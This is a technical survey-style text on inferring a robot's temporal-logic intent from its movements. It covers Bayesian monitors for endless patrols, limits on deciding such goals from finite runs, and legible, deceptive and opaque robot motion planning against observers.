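The 2021 monitor could not have distinguished a robot that will visit the lab once (◇a) from one that will keep coming back (□◇a). In 2023, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan published a monitor that keeps tracking the robot after its first visit. It accepts any Büchi automaton as a hypothesis, so an observer can include patrols among the hypotheses. In tests, it picked the right patrol from a short list. But every patrol on those lists was endless, and an observer who also considers patrols that stop has much less evidence for choosing between them.

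### A monitor with two levels

The lower level predicts which labelled region the robot will enter next. Much like the 2021 monitor, it assumes noisy rationality and updates after every step, but its only hypotheses are single regions. For each region, it excludes routes that pass through another region, since the robot would enter that one first.

The upper level updates only when the robot arrives in a labelled region. If the robot walks from the dock to the lab and back, the upper level receives three labels: b, a, b. Each hypothesis is an automaton for a whole mission. The monitor keeps a probability for every state of every automaton, because a nondeterministic automaton can be in any of several states after the same labels, and those states lead to different predictions. An intent's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its automaton's states.

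The monitor forecasts by sampling a next region from the lower level and updating the upper level as if the robot had arrived there. It then samples one automaton state and simulates that automaton to generate the later regions. Each simulated future therefore follows a single mission, whereas the 2021 monitor sampled a new intent at every step.

The upper level updates only when the robot arrives at a region, so it does not register a robot that stops between regions. If the robot patrols for fifty rounds and then paces between cells 4 and 5 forever, the upper level receives no new label, and the belief in the patrol stays where it was after the fiftieth round.

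### The cost of an endless mission

Noisy rationality needs a cost for completing the goal, and a patrol is never complete. In his slides, Sankaranarayanan names extending cost and rationality to temporal logic as the challenge for this approach. The 2023 paper offers three ways to put a finite price on an endless run:

- *discounted cost* multiplies the cost of the jth trip between regions by λʲ, for some λ between 0 and 1;
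- *cost to the first accepting state* ignores everything after that state;
- *blended cost* adds the full cost up to the first accepting state to the discounted cost of the rest.

The cost of satisfying the formula from a given state is then the infimum of the costs of all accepting runs from that state, meaning the greatest number that none of those costs falls below.

Yoon and Sankaranarayanan give the example of a robot that may stay in region p₁ for any finite time and must then alternate between p₁ and p₂ forever. The automaton has a waiting state at p₁, a state at p₂, and an accepting state for each return to p₁. Every trip has a cost of 10, staying put has a cost of 0, and λ is 1/2.

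With discounted cost, a robot that starts at once has a total cost of 10 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 10. If it first waits for n turns, the cost of every trip is halved n more times, so the total falls to 10/2ⁿ. The infimum is 0, but only a robot that waits forever reaches it, and that robot violates the formula.

The finite-evidence problem also arises in the cost model. The formula permits any finite delay, so runs with arbitrarily long finite delays can satisfy it, but the limit of those runs does not. An infimum does not distinguish the satisfying runs from that limit.

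If the robot waits, the monitor assigns it a penalty of 0 now and 0 later. If it starts, the penalty is 10 for the trip and another 10 for the rest of the patrol. Waiting is therefore e^(20β) times as probable as starting. At β = 1, the predicted probability that the robot sets out is about one in 500 million, and raising β lowers it further, towards zero for a perfectly rational robot.

When cost is measured to the first accepting state, starting has a total cost of 20, with 10 for the trip out and 10 for the trip back. Waiting has no immediate cost and leaves the same 20 remaining. At every β, the robot is therefore equally likely to start or wait on each turn, even if it is perfectly efficient.

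| Cost | Total if the robot starts at once | Infimum over all delays | Odds of waiting against starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted | 10 | 0 | e^(20β) to 1 |
| To first accepting state | 20 | 20 | 1 to 1 |
| Blended | 22.5 | 20 | e^(5β) to 1 |

The blended cost still rewards delay because its discount is measured from the start of the run, so waiting shrinks the part of the cost that comes after the first accepting state.

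With the coin, the robot eventually moves with probability 1. The coin also makes delay evidence against the patrol hypothesis, under which ten waits in a row have a probability of only 1 in 1,024. The formula allows ten waits, or even ten million, so this evidence comes entirely from the coin.

A similar coin flip decides when a robot with the goal ◇□a has settled in the lab. The goal's automaton has one state for a robot that may still leave and another for one that has settled. Each further reading of a moves half of the probability remaining in the first state to the second. After ten readings, 99.9% of the hypothesis's probability is in the settled state, and all of that share is lost if the robot then leaves for the dock. The departure therefore counts heavily against ◇□a, even though ◇□a allows the robot to leave any finite number of times.

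Adding a cost for each turn of waiting helps in one case. If that cost were 1, as in the corridor, the cost to the first accepting state would favour starting by e^β to 1. With discounting, even this cost would not help, because the total cost of waiting forever would be only 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

### What the monitor can rule out

Yoon and Sankaranarayanan state as a theorem that a hypothesis keeps a positive probability exactly when some infinite continuation of the labels seen so far would satisfy it. If no continuation would, the labels form a bad prefix and the probability falls to zero. The extension argument shows that □◇a and ◇□a have no bad prefixes in the corridor, so their probabilities cannot fall to zero there.

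Once a hypothesis's probability reaches zero, it stays there, because this monitor lacks the mixing step of the 2021 monitor. The paper suggests modelling changes of mind as a small probability of jumping from any state to the start of any automaton. A refuted intent could then return, and the theorem would no longer hold for it.

Together, the hypotheses must cover every possible sequence of labels, so the monitor includes a *default* hypothesis, an automaton that accepts every sequence. It represents the case in which none of the listed missions explains the robot's behaviour. The 2021 monitor had no such hypothesis. By the theorem, the default's probability never reaches 0, so no other hypothesis's probability ever reaches 1.

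Observations can still favor a specific mission over the default, because the default divides its probability among several regions. Suppose there are six regions, all equally far apart, and the default gives each of the other five a probability of 1/5 of being next. A mission that visits three regions in a fixed order gives the correct next region a probability of 1. Each arrival that matches this order multiplies the mission's odds against the default by 5, so three such arrivals raise even odds to 125 to 1.

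The printed update rule would not produce this result. It divides a hypothesis's probability for each transition by its total probability for all transitions with the observed label. A hypothesis that gave the region a 1% chance would then keep as much belief as one that gave it a 100% chance. Since the paper's explanation of its results depends on costs, the program presumably applies Bayes' rule without that division.

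### Visitors and workers

The test used the *THÖR* recordings again, which cover nine people. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan divided the room into 100 by 50 cells with six labelled regions, p₀ to p₅, and wrote a formula for each of three roles:

- six *visitors* keep strolling among p₀, p₁, p₂ and p₃ in any order;
- a *laboratory worker* goes round p₀, p₂ and p₄ in a fixed order;
- a *utility worker* goes between p₁ and p₄.

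Each formula also forbids all the other regions. The ninth person, an inspector, scanned codes at many additional points, and the 2023 paper gives no formula for that role.

The monitor faced four sets of hypotheses, each with the default added.

| Hypotheses | What the monitor found |
|---|---|
| one that fits none of the roles | most of the belief went to the default |
| the three true roles | the true role was the most probable |
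| the true roles and three random patrols | the true role was still the most probable, with weaker results |
| the true roles and ten random patrols | the same, with further weakening |

When the true roles were on the list, the monitor also predicted the workers' next three regions well. With only a wrong hypothesis, it could still predict the next region, which comes from the lower level, but not the two after that. The computation took less than a second on average.

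Visitors were harder on both counts. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan explain that visitors' routes were far from optimal. This is because visitors could not choose a nearby region over a distant one, which is the choice that noisy rationality is meant to predict. *THÖR* reports that they drew a random card at each stop to learn where to go next.

The visitors' formula is also less specific. In the example with equal distances, it gives each of three possible next regions a probability of 1/3. Each correct arrival therefore raises its odds relative to the default by a factor of only 5/3, so it needs ten correct arrivals to gain as much as the laboratory worker's formula gains in three. Even a visitor who always took the shortest route would take longer to identify than a laboratory worker.

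The experiment shows that an observer can recognise a recurring mission from a few arrivals, if the mission is on the list. It doesn't test whether the observer can tell an endless mission from one that ends, because the random patrols were endless too. They followed the same pattern as the true ones, with different regions to visit and avoid. The people, however, stopped when a moderator called out, after about four to eight minutes of recording in each round. "Go between p₁ and p₄ until somebody calls" would have described the utility worker's task better, and it predicts the same movements up to the call.

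### A thousand visits, or no end of them

Suppose an observer adds the intent "visit the lab n times, then never again" to the list for every number n. After m visits, the trajectory rules out every such intent with n less than m. It is still consistent with those where n is at least m, and with □◇a.

The robot's movements provide no evidence for □◇a over the finite patrols that remain. A robot with 60 visits to make and a robot with infinitely many both have to walk back to the lab after the fiftieth. Assuming the robot is noisily rational doesn't help distinguish the two missions, because a step in the wrong direction adds two moves to either one. The ratio of the two missions' probabilities is therefore the same after fifty visits as it was at the start.

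If π∞ is the starting probability of □◇a and πₙ that of exactly n visits, the belief in □◇a after m visits is

π∞ / (π∞ + πₘ + πₘ₊₁ + πₘ₊₂ + …).

The visits only remove terms from the sum. How much this raises the observer's belief in □◇a depends on their prior.

| Starting belief | After 50 visits | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% forever; otherwise a 10% chance of stopping after each visit | 64% | 99.7% | over 99.99% |
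| 1% forever; otherwise a chance of 1/m of making at least m visits | 34% | 50% | 91% |
| 50% forever; 50% exactly 1,000 visits | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0% forever | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the robot keeps visiting a, any observer who started with some belief in □◇a will eventually become nearly certain of it, because the rest of the sum shrinks towards zero. But after seeing the same hundred visits, the observers in the table range from disbelief to near certainty.

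The length of the hypothesis list matters as much. A monitor with finitely many hypotheses can include finite patrols only up to some limit, say 20 visits. The twenty-first visit then rules out all of them, leaving only □◇a and the default. Belief in an endless patrol jumps only because the list included no finite patrol of more than 20 visits.

An observer can defend some starting beliefs better than others. Operators rarely ask for exactly 7,312 rounds, and the standard patrolling pattern that Menghi and colleagues compiled doesn't specify a number, so it is reasonable to give very little belief to any particular large n. It is harder to justify giving so little belief to "until the shift ends" or "until the battery runs low", because robots often have such instructions and the trajectory shows no sign of them until they take effect. These distinctions don't affect predictions of the next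 few regions, since the robot would visit the same ones under any of these intents.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar puzzle, Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds. Every emerald seen so far is green, which fits both "all emeralds are green" and, for any future time t, "emeralds are green if examined before t and blue otherwise". The entry defends guessing "all green" because of how that strategy performs in the long run. An inquirer who assumes "all green" until a blue emerald turns up will eventually settle on the truth in either case, but one who always expects the next emerald to be blue will never settle on "all green", even if it is true. The first inquirer still never knows for certain that the current answer is final.

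Likewise, an observer could presume that a patrol is endless until the robot stops. But an observer can't see the end of a patrol the way they could see a blue emerald, because a robot that has finished for good and is standing at the dock looks just like one on a long break.

That difference is fatal to the guarantee. Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, call a hypothesis decidable in the limit if some method, on every possible sequence of observations, eventually gives the right answer and sticks to it. No method does this for □◇a in the corridor. Take any method that answers "yes" or "no" after each step, and let the robot behave as follows:

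1. It waits at the dock until the method answers "no". This must happen, because if the robot waited forever, "no" would be right.
2. It then makes at least one trip to the lab and back, and continues patrolling until the method answers "yes". This must happen too, because if the robot patrolled forever, "yes" would be right.
3. It returns to the dock and starts again.

The robot visits the lab infinitely often, but the method changes its answer infinitely often. This also applies to a Bayesian monitor that answers "yes" whenever its belief in □◇a exceeds one half. Such a monitor can do well on runs to which it assigns high probability, but it will always fail on some runs.

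### Setting a deadline

A limit on the length of a break removes this difficulty. Suppose the goal is to be in the lab at least once in any 20 consecutive steps. Like the delivery goal with a time limit, this is a safety formula. Twenty consecutive steps outside the lab refute it, but no finite trajectory can confirm it. Schulte and Juhl point out that anything refutable in this way is decidable in the limit, because one can answer "yes" until the refutation comes and "no" from then on.

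Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, attributes this effect of deadlines to time always advancing. A deadline can expire only if the clock reaches it, and in the corridor each step advances the clock by one tick.

People often state recurring tasks with deadlines. In an example from Tumova and colleagues, a robot must visit the kitchen every hour and the other rooms every two hours. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi remark in *From Liveness to Promptness* that even when software designers write "eventually", they tend to mean "within k steps" for some unnamed k, and often would not accept a system with unbounded waiting times.

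Still, the deadline changes the goal. Every run that meets it satisfies □◇a, but some runs that satisfy □◇a miss it. A robot that takes one 25-step break to recharge, and otherwise patrols perfectly forever, satisfies □◇a but permanently violates the deadline requirement. With the limit at 20, a robot that shuttles between dock and lab also misses the deadline if it takes a single wrong step. An observer inferring the intent of an imperfect robot has to allow some slack, and must guess how much that robot needs.

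A specification can avoid guessing the limit k by requiring only that *some* limit exist. Kupferman and colleagues introduce an operator for this, "prompt eventually", which a system satisfies if a single k works for all its runs. The requirement is stronger than plain "eventually". If a robot waits at the dock for one step after its first round, two after its second, and so on, it visits the lab infinitely often, yet no k bounds the gaps between visits. But leaving k open removes the advantage that a fixed deadline gave an observer, because no finite trajectory can refute the claim that a limit exists. However long the current break has lasted, a larger k would allow it.

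The 2023 monitor could not use a deadline measured in steps, because its upper level skips unlabelled cells and so does not count steps. It could represent only limits such as "visit the lab at least once in every three arrivals".

### Declaring an end

A more radical substitute is to treat the run as finite. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi study LTL formulas over finite sequences, a logic they call LTLf. Every formula is either true or false of a complete sequence, so an observer who has seen the whole run can tell whether it satisfied any given LTLf goal.

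The price is that familiar formulas change their meaning.

| Formula | Endless run | Run with a last step |
|---|---|---|
| □◇a | in the lab infinitely often | in the lab at the last step |
| ◇□a | in the lab for good from some time on | in the lab at the last step |
| □(b → ◇a) | every visit to the dock has a later visit to the lab | the same, before the run ends |

De Giacomo and Vardi explain the first two rows. If the robot must visit the lab at or after every step, including the last, then it must be in the lab at the last step. A robot that idles at the dock for a thousand steps and reaches the lab just as the run ends therefore satisfies □◇a, while one that patrols for fifty rounds and happens to finish in cell 5 does not. The delivery goal in the third row still has a sensible meaning because its "eventually" depends on a visit to the dock.

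This change would let a planner stop early. *Planning with SiMBA* (Ho, Sunberg and Lahijanian, 2022) describes a planner for LTLf tasks, such as visiting A and B in any order and then going to C while avoiding D. The planner turns the formula into an automaton for finite words and finishes the plan as soon as it reaches an accepting state. Given □◇a in the corridor, such a planner could walk the robot five cells to the lab and stop. That is also the shortest plan for ◇a, so the two intents would again be indistinguishable, this time because the planner would be treating them as the same task.

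Someone also has to mark when the run ends. De Giacomo and Vardi translate LTLf back into ordinary LTL by adding a label that is true during the run and false forever after. For an observer, a power light or the moderator's call in the THÖR recordings could signal that change.

With such a signal, an observer can combine the two substitutes into a goal that still describes a patrol. The robot must be in the lab at least once in any 20 consecutive steps until the light goes off. An absence of 20 consecutive steps before then refutes this goal, and the goal is confirmed if there is no such absence by the time the light goes off. The goal no longer covers anything the robot does after that point.

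## Can a robot signal its goal early, or hide it?

So far, the robot has planned its route without considering observers, but a planner can also choose a route based on what an observer will conclude from it. Revealing the goal early may be useful when a robot works beside people, while hiding it may be useful when the robot is carrying something valuable.

### Legible and predictable routes

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of motion. A movement is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* (2014) compares this to handwriting, since people write out of habit in a private diary and more carefully in a letter.

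The shortest route is usually the predictable one, and it is also legible unless the shortest routes to several goals begin the same way. In the storeroom below, # marks a shelf, and the robot starts at S. Its goal is q, but the observer thinks p and q are equally likely. Each move up, down, left or right adds 1 to the route's length.

```
[p] .  .  . [q]
 .  #  .  #  .
 .  #  .  #  .
 .  #  .  #  .
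 .  #  S  #  .
 .  .  .  .  .
```

The direct route goes up the middle aisle and then right, which takes six moves. The robot can also step down, go right along the bottom row, and then go up the outer aisle, which takes eight moves.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, apply noisy rationality to the whole route so far instead of to each step. The probability of that route, given a goal G, is roughly proportional to

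exp(−(c + V_G(now) − V_G(start))),

where c is the cost so far and V_G is the lowest cost of reaching G from a given cell. The expression in the inner brackets is the extra distance that the route has added to the trip. When we divide the probability for q by the probability for p, c cancels. Both goals are six moves from S, so the likelihood ratio is exp(V_p(now) − V_q(now)).

| Moves made | Ratio on the six-move route | Ratio on the eight-move route |
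|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 55 |
| 4 | 1 | 55 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 6 | 55 (arrival) | 55 |
| 8 | | 55 (arrival) |

By taking two extra moves, the robot makes the observer 98% confident after three moves instead of only on arrival. The ratio rises no higher than 55 because p and q are four moves apart, which limits V_p − V_q to at most 4.

Dragan and Srinivasa score legibility as the average probability of the true goal along the route, with more weight on the early part. If the weight falls steadily to zero on arrival, the direct route scores 0.52 and the longer one 0.76. A clearer route isn't always longer. Without the shelves, the robot could go right first and then up, reaching a ratio of 55 after two moves and the goal after six.

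### When exaggeration backfires

Because c cancels, the ratio does not reflect how wasteful a route is. It also compares only p and q. Suppose the observer considers a third destination, r, in the bottom right corner. After three moves on the longer route, the robot is in r, and the evidence favours r over q by 7.4 to 1. The evidence favours q over r only once the robot is two cells up the outer aisle.

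Dragan and Srinivasa found that a planner that maximises legibility can keep exaggerating without limit, so they capped how inefficient the route could be. They tested both the idea and the cap with people recruited online.

In the first experiment, viewers watched a simulated dot, a two-armed robot or a person reach for one of two nearby objects, and stopped the video when they thought they knew which one. A wrong guess scored 0, and a right guess scored more the earlier it came. Viewers averaged 6.75 for legible movements and 5.73 for predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The difference between legible and predictable movements was statistically significant but small.

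One likely reason is that people disagree about what an efficient robot would do. Viewers found the two-armed robot's direct reach no more predictable than its exaggerated one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected the robot to move and got five different answers, including a grasp from above and a push against the other object.

In the second experiment, legibility rose as the cap increased to 40, in the planner's units of cost, but did not improve further at caps up to 320. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. They were more confident of the right goal at a cap of 40 than at 320, and more inclined at 320 to think the robot was heading for neither object.

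### Legible plans

The same approach works for sequences of actions, such as loading a truck and driving it to another city. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, use existing planners for PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems. Their method works as follows:

1. An existing planner produces up to 200 different plans for the true goal.
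2. A simulated observer reads each plan one action at a time. For every candidate goal, it compares the cost of the cheapest plan with the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the actions seen so far. The closer these costs are, the more probable the goal.
3. The method averages each plan's legibility over its steps, subtracts a penalty for length, and picks the plan with the highest result.

The experiments covered nine kinds of problem, with four candidate goals each. For four of these kinds, the table compares the chosen plans with the lowest-cost plans when the observer sees every action.

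| Problem | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Length, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | × 1.32 | × 1.10 | × 1.26 | × 1.10 |
| Logistics | × 3.08 | × 3.21 | × 1.43 | × 1.17 |
| Blocks | × 2.44 | × 6.24 | × 1.24 | × 2.54 |
| Intrusion | × 1.00 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 |

How much efficiency a plan must lose to be legible varies greatly by problem. The loss was small on the campus problems, no plan was clearer than the most efficient one on the intrusion problems, and the clearest plans for stacking blocks were unreasonably long. The observers were simulations that used the planner's own formula, so the results do not show that people would find the plans clearer.

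The planner also has to use the map the observer has in mind. In Persiani and Hellström's example, a scout robot searches a building while a commander outside follows it on a map that shows no obstacles. The robot crosses rough ground to avoid the other rooms, because on the commander's map that route points clearly to its destination.

A robot that shares control with a person can't plan the whole route in advance. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that guesses which object its user wants and helps to reach it. The arm chooses each movement partly by the likelihood ratio between that object and the closest alternative, so the user can see whether the guess is right. In studies with 20 people in simulation and 15 using a real arm, users understood the robot's guess better and needed less effort than with ordinary assistance.

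### Certainty by agreement

An observer with a likelihood ratio of 55 can still be wrong. Gah and Yong (2024) aim for certainty in *An STL Formulation for Intent-Expressive Motion Planning and Intent Estimation*. They write intents in signal temporal logic (STL), which puts time limits on conditions about measured quantities such as position. Their planner computes routes for all intents together, requiring any two routes to produce different measurements at some point within the first few steps, even with the worst noise allowed. The observer then discards each intent whose route could not have produced the measurements, until one is left.

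In their example, a rover has to visit two regions within 15 steps, and the intents differ in which region it visits first. The sets of measurements possible under each intent no longer overlap after step 5, and in the simulated run the observer identified the intent within four steps. For a simpler pair of destinations, planning took 33.6 seconds, while their previous method had not finished after 24 hours.

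This certainty depends on the observer knowing which route goes with which intent and trusting the robot to choose its route honestly. The method covers only intents with deadlines, so it excludes an endless patrol.

### Decoys and unpredictable arrivals

A robot can use the same calculations to mislead. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) plan routes that are clear to friendly observers and unclear to hostile ones, when each sees only part of the area. Against a hostile observer, the robot can keep its goal ambiguous or head for a decoy. In the storeroom, the direct route is ambiguous for four moves. The robot could also turn left at the top of the aisle before doubling back to q. This would add two moves and make the observer briefly favour p by 7.4 to 1.

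In one test by Yammanuru and colleagues, a hostile observer saw part of the robot's path. The straight route had a legibility of 0.44 and the decoy route 0.27. A route entirely out of the observer's view scored 0, but only because they give every goal a probability of 0 when the observer sees nothing. A Bayesian observer would keep its starting beliefs. The researchers also note that a hostile observer may learn to recognise a repeated trick.

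*You Don't Know When I Will Arrive* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) assumes a much better informed opponent, who knows the map, the task and the robot's controller. In the paper's example, the opponent is an intruder who also sees every position. The robot starts in region 1, collects a message in region 2 and broadcasts it from region 6. The intruder has one chance to break into the broadcast, so it needs to know exactly when the robot will reach region 6. If the robot goes from 2 to 3 to 6, the intruder knows from the start that the robot will arrive at step 3.

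The remedy uses the robot's imprecision. Two doors out of region 2 are so close together that the robot can't control whether it ends up in region 4 or 5. From 4 it may reach either 5 or 6, and from 5 it goes to 6. The trip now takes three or four moves, and the intruder can be certain of the arrival time only once the robot is in region 5, one move before it arrives.

Chen and colleagues call a controller *K-step unpredictable* if the intruder can never be certain, K or more steps ahead, of the exact step at which the robot will finish. Their algorithm finds such a controller whenever one exists, though its running time is exponential in the size of the system. The controller hides only when the robot will deliver the message. Because it guarantees delivery, an intruder who knows the controller can be sure before the first move that the robot will deliver the message.

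*Secure Your Intention* (2020) introduces *pre-opacity*, an intruder's inability to predict, a given number of steps ahead, that a system will visit a secret state. *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (2025) applies this idea to planning. The robot's route must leave open a plausible alternative that stays out of the secret region, even if the intruder sees every exact position.

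### Opacity

Pre-opacity is one form of *opacity*. In *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems*, Yin (2026) calls a system opaque if an outside observer can never know for certain that it is, was or will be in a secret state. For a secret event s in the past, Bollig writes this as □¬K P s, which means that at every step (□) the observer does not know (¬K) that s has happened (P s). So for every trajectory that includes s, there must be another that produces the same observations but does not include s.

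Suppose the secret is a visit to the corridor's hazard room, and sensors again report only when the robot is at the dock or in the lab. A quick visit from cell 9 produces the same sensor reports as a detour to cell 8 and back, but a one-step wait in the hazard room can reveal the visit through the robot's arrival time, so the corridor is not opaque.

A controller could make the corridor opaque by never letting the robot wait in the hazard room. It would also have to allow the detour to cell 8 wherever it allowed a visit, because an observer who knows the controller considers only runs the controller permits.

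This definition only prevents the observer from being sure that the robot has been in the hazard room. If the robot reaches the lab at step 5, the observer can be sure that it has not, because it had no time to go there. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (2026) gives a two-sided version, in which the observer can never be sure either way. This version suits a secret fixed before the run begins, such as which of two programs the robot has loaded.

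Opacity also requires only that an observer can't be certain the secret event happened. A system can be opaque even if the innocent event that looks the same is a million times less probable than the secret one. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) has the more demanding aim of finding controllers that keep an observer as uncertain as possible about the robot's progress towards a temporal-logic goal.

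### What movement cannot signal

If the observer doesn't know the controller, no finite trajectory in the corridor shows whether □◇a holds. A robot can therefore keep an endless patrol secret without doing anything special, but it can't prove through its movements that its patrol is endless. With ◇a, the robot can signal its goal early by taking a legible route to the lab, then show that ◇a holds by arriving.

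Suppose a robot will patrol forever and is designed to signal this to an observer. It may pause at the lab door, trace a figure on the floor, or make any other movement its designers think of. Suppose an imitator runs the same program, except that after N steps it goes to the dock and stays there. For the first N steps, the two programs produce the same movements with the same probabilities, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1.

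No rule for interpreting the robot's movements can confirm that it will patrol forever. Any observer that reaches this conclusion does so after some finite number of steps. It would reach the same conclusion about an imitator that patrols for more steps than that and then parks.

A code like Gah and Yong's does not help either. The robot and the observer could agree that a first step to cell 4 means "I will patrol forever". The robot could then state its goal early and with little effort, but an imitator can take the same step, so the step gives the observer no reason to believe the claim.

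A robot can do better if the map lets it commit itself, for example by going through a one-way door into the lab. The original corridor allows no such move.

There, the observer needs information about the robot itself. Someone who reads the two programs can see the imitator's extra instruction at once.

The observer must still be sure that the disclosed program is the one running and that nobody will replace it. The robot's movements can expose a false disclosure, but they can't confirm that the robot is running the disclosed program, because an imitator could publish the patroller's program as its own.

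Disclosure also helps people from whom the operator would rather hide the robot's movements. Chen and colleagues consider it normal for controllers designed in advance to be public, and a burglar who has read a fixed patrol program knows when the robot will be at the far end of the building. But an operator can disclose that the patrol will continue without disclosing its timetable. Suppose the published program sends the robot back and forth between the dock and the lab, with a random wait of one or two steps at the dock. Every run visits the lab infinitely often, so anyone who trusts the program can be sure of □◇a. But a burglar who sees every move can never be certain more than ten steps ahead when the robot will next arrive in the lab.
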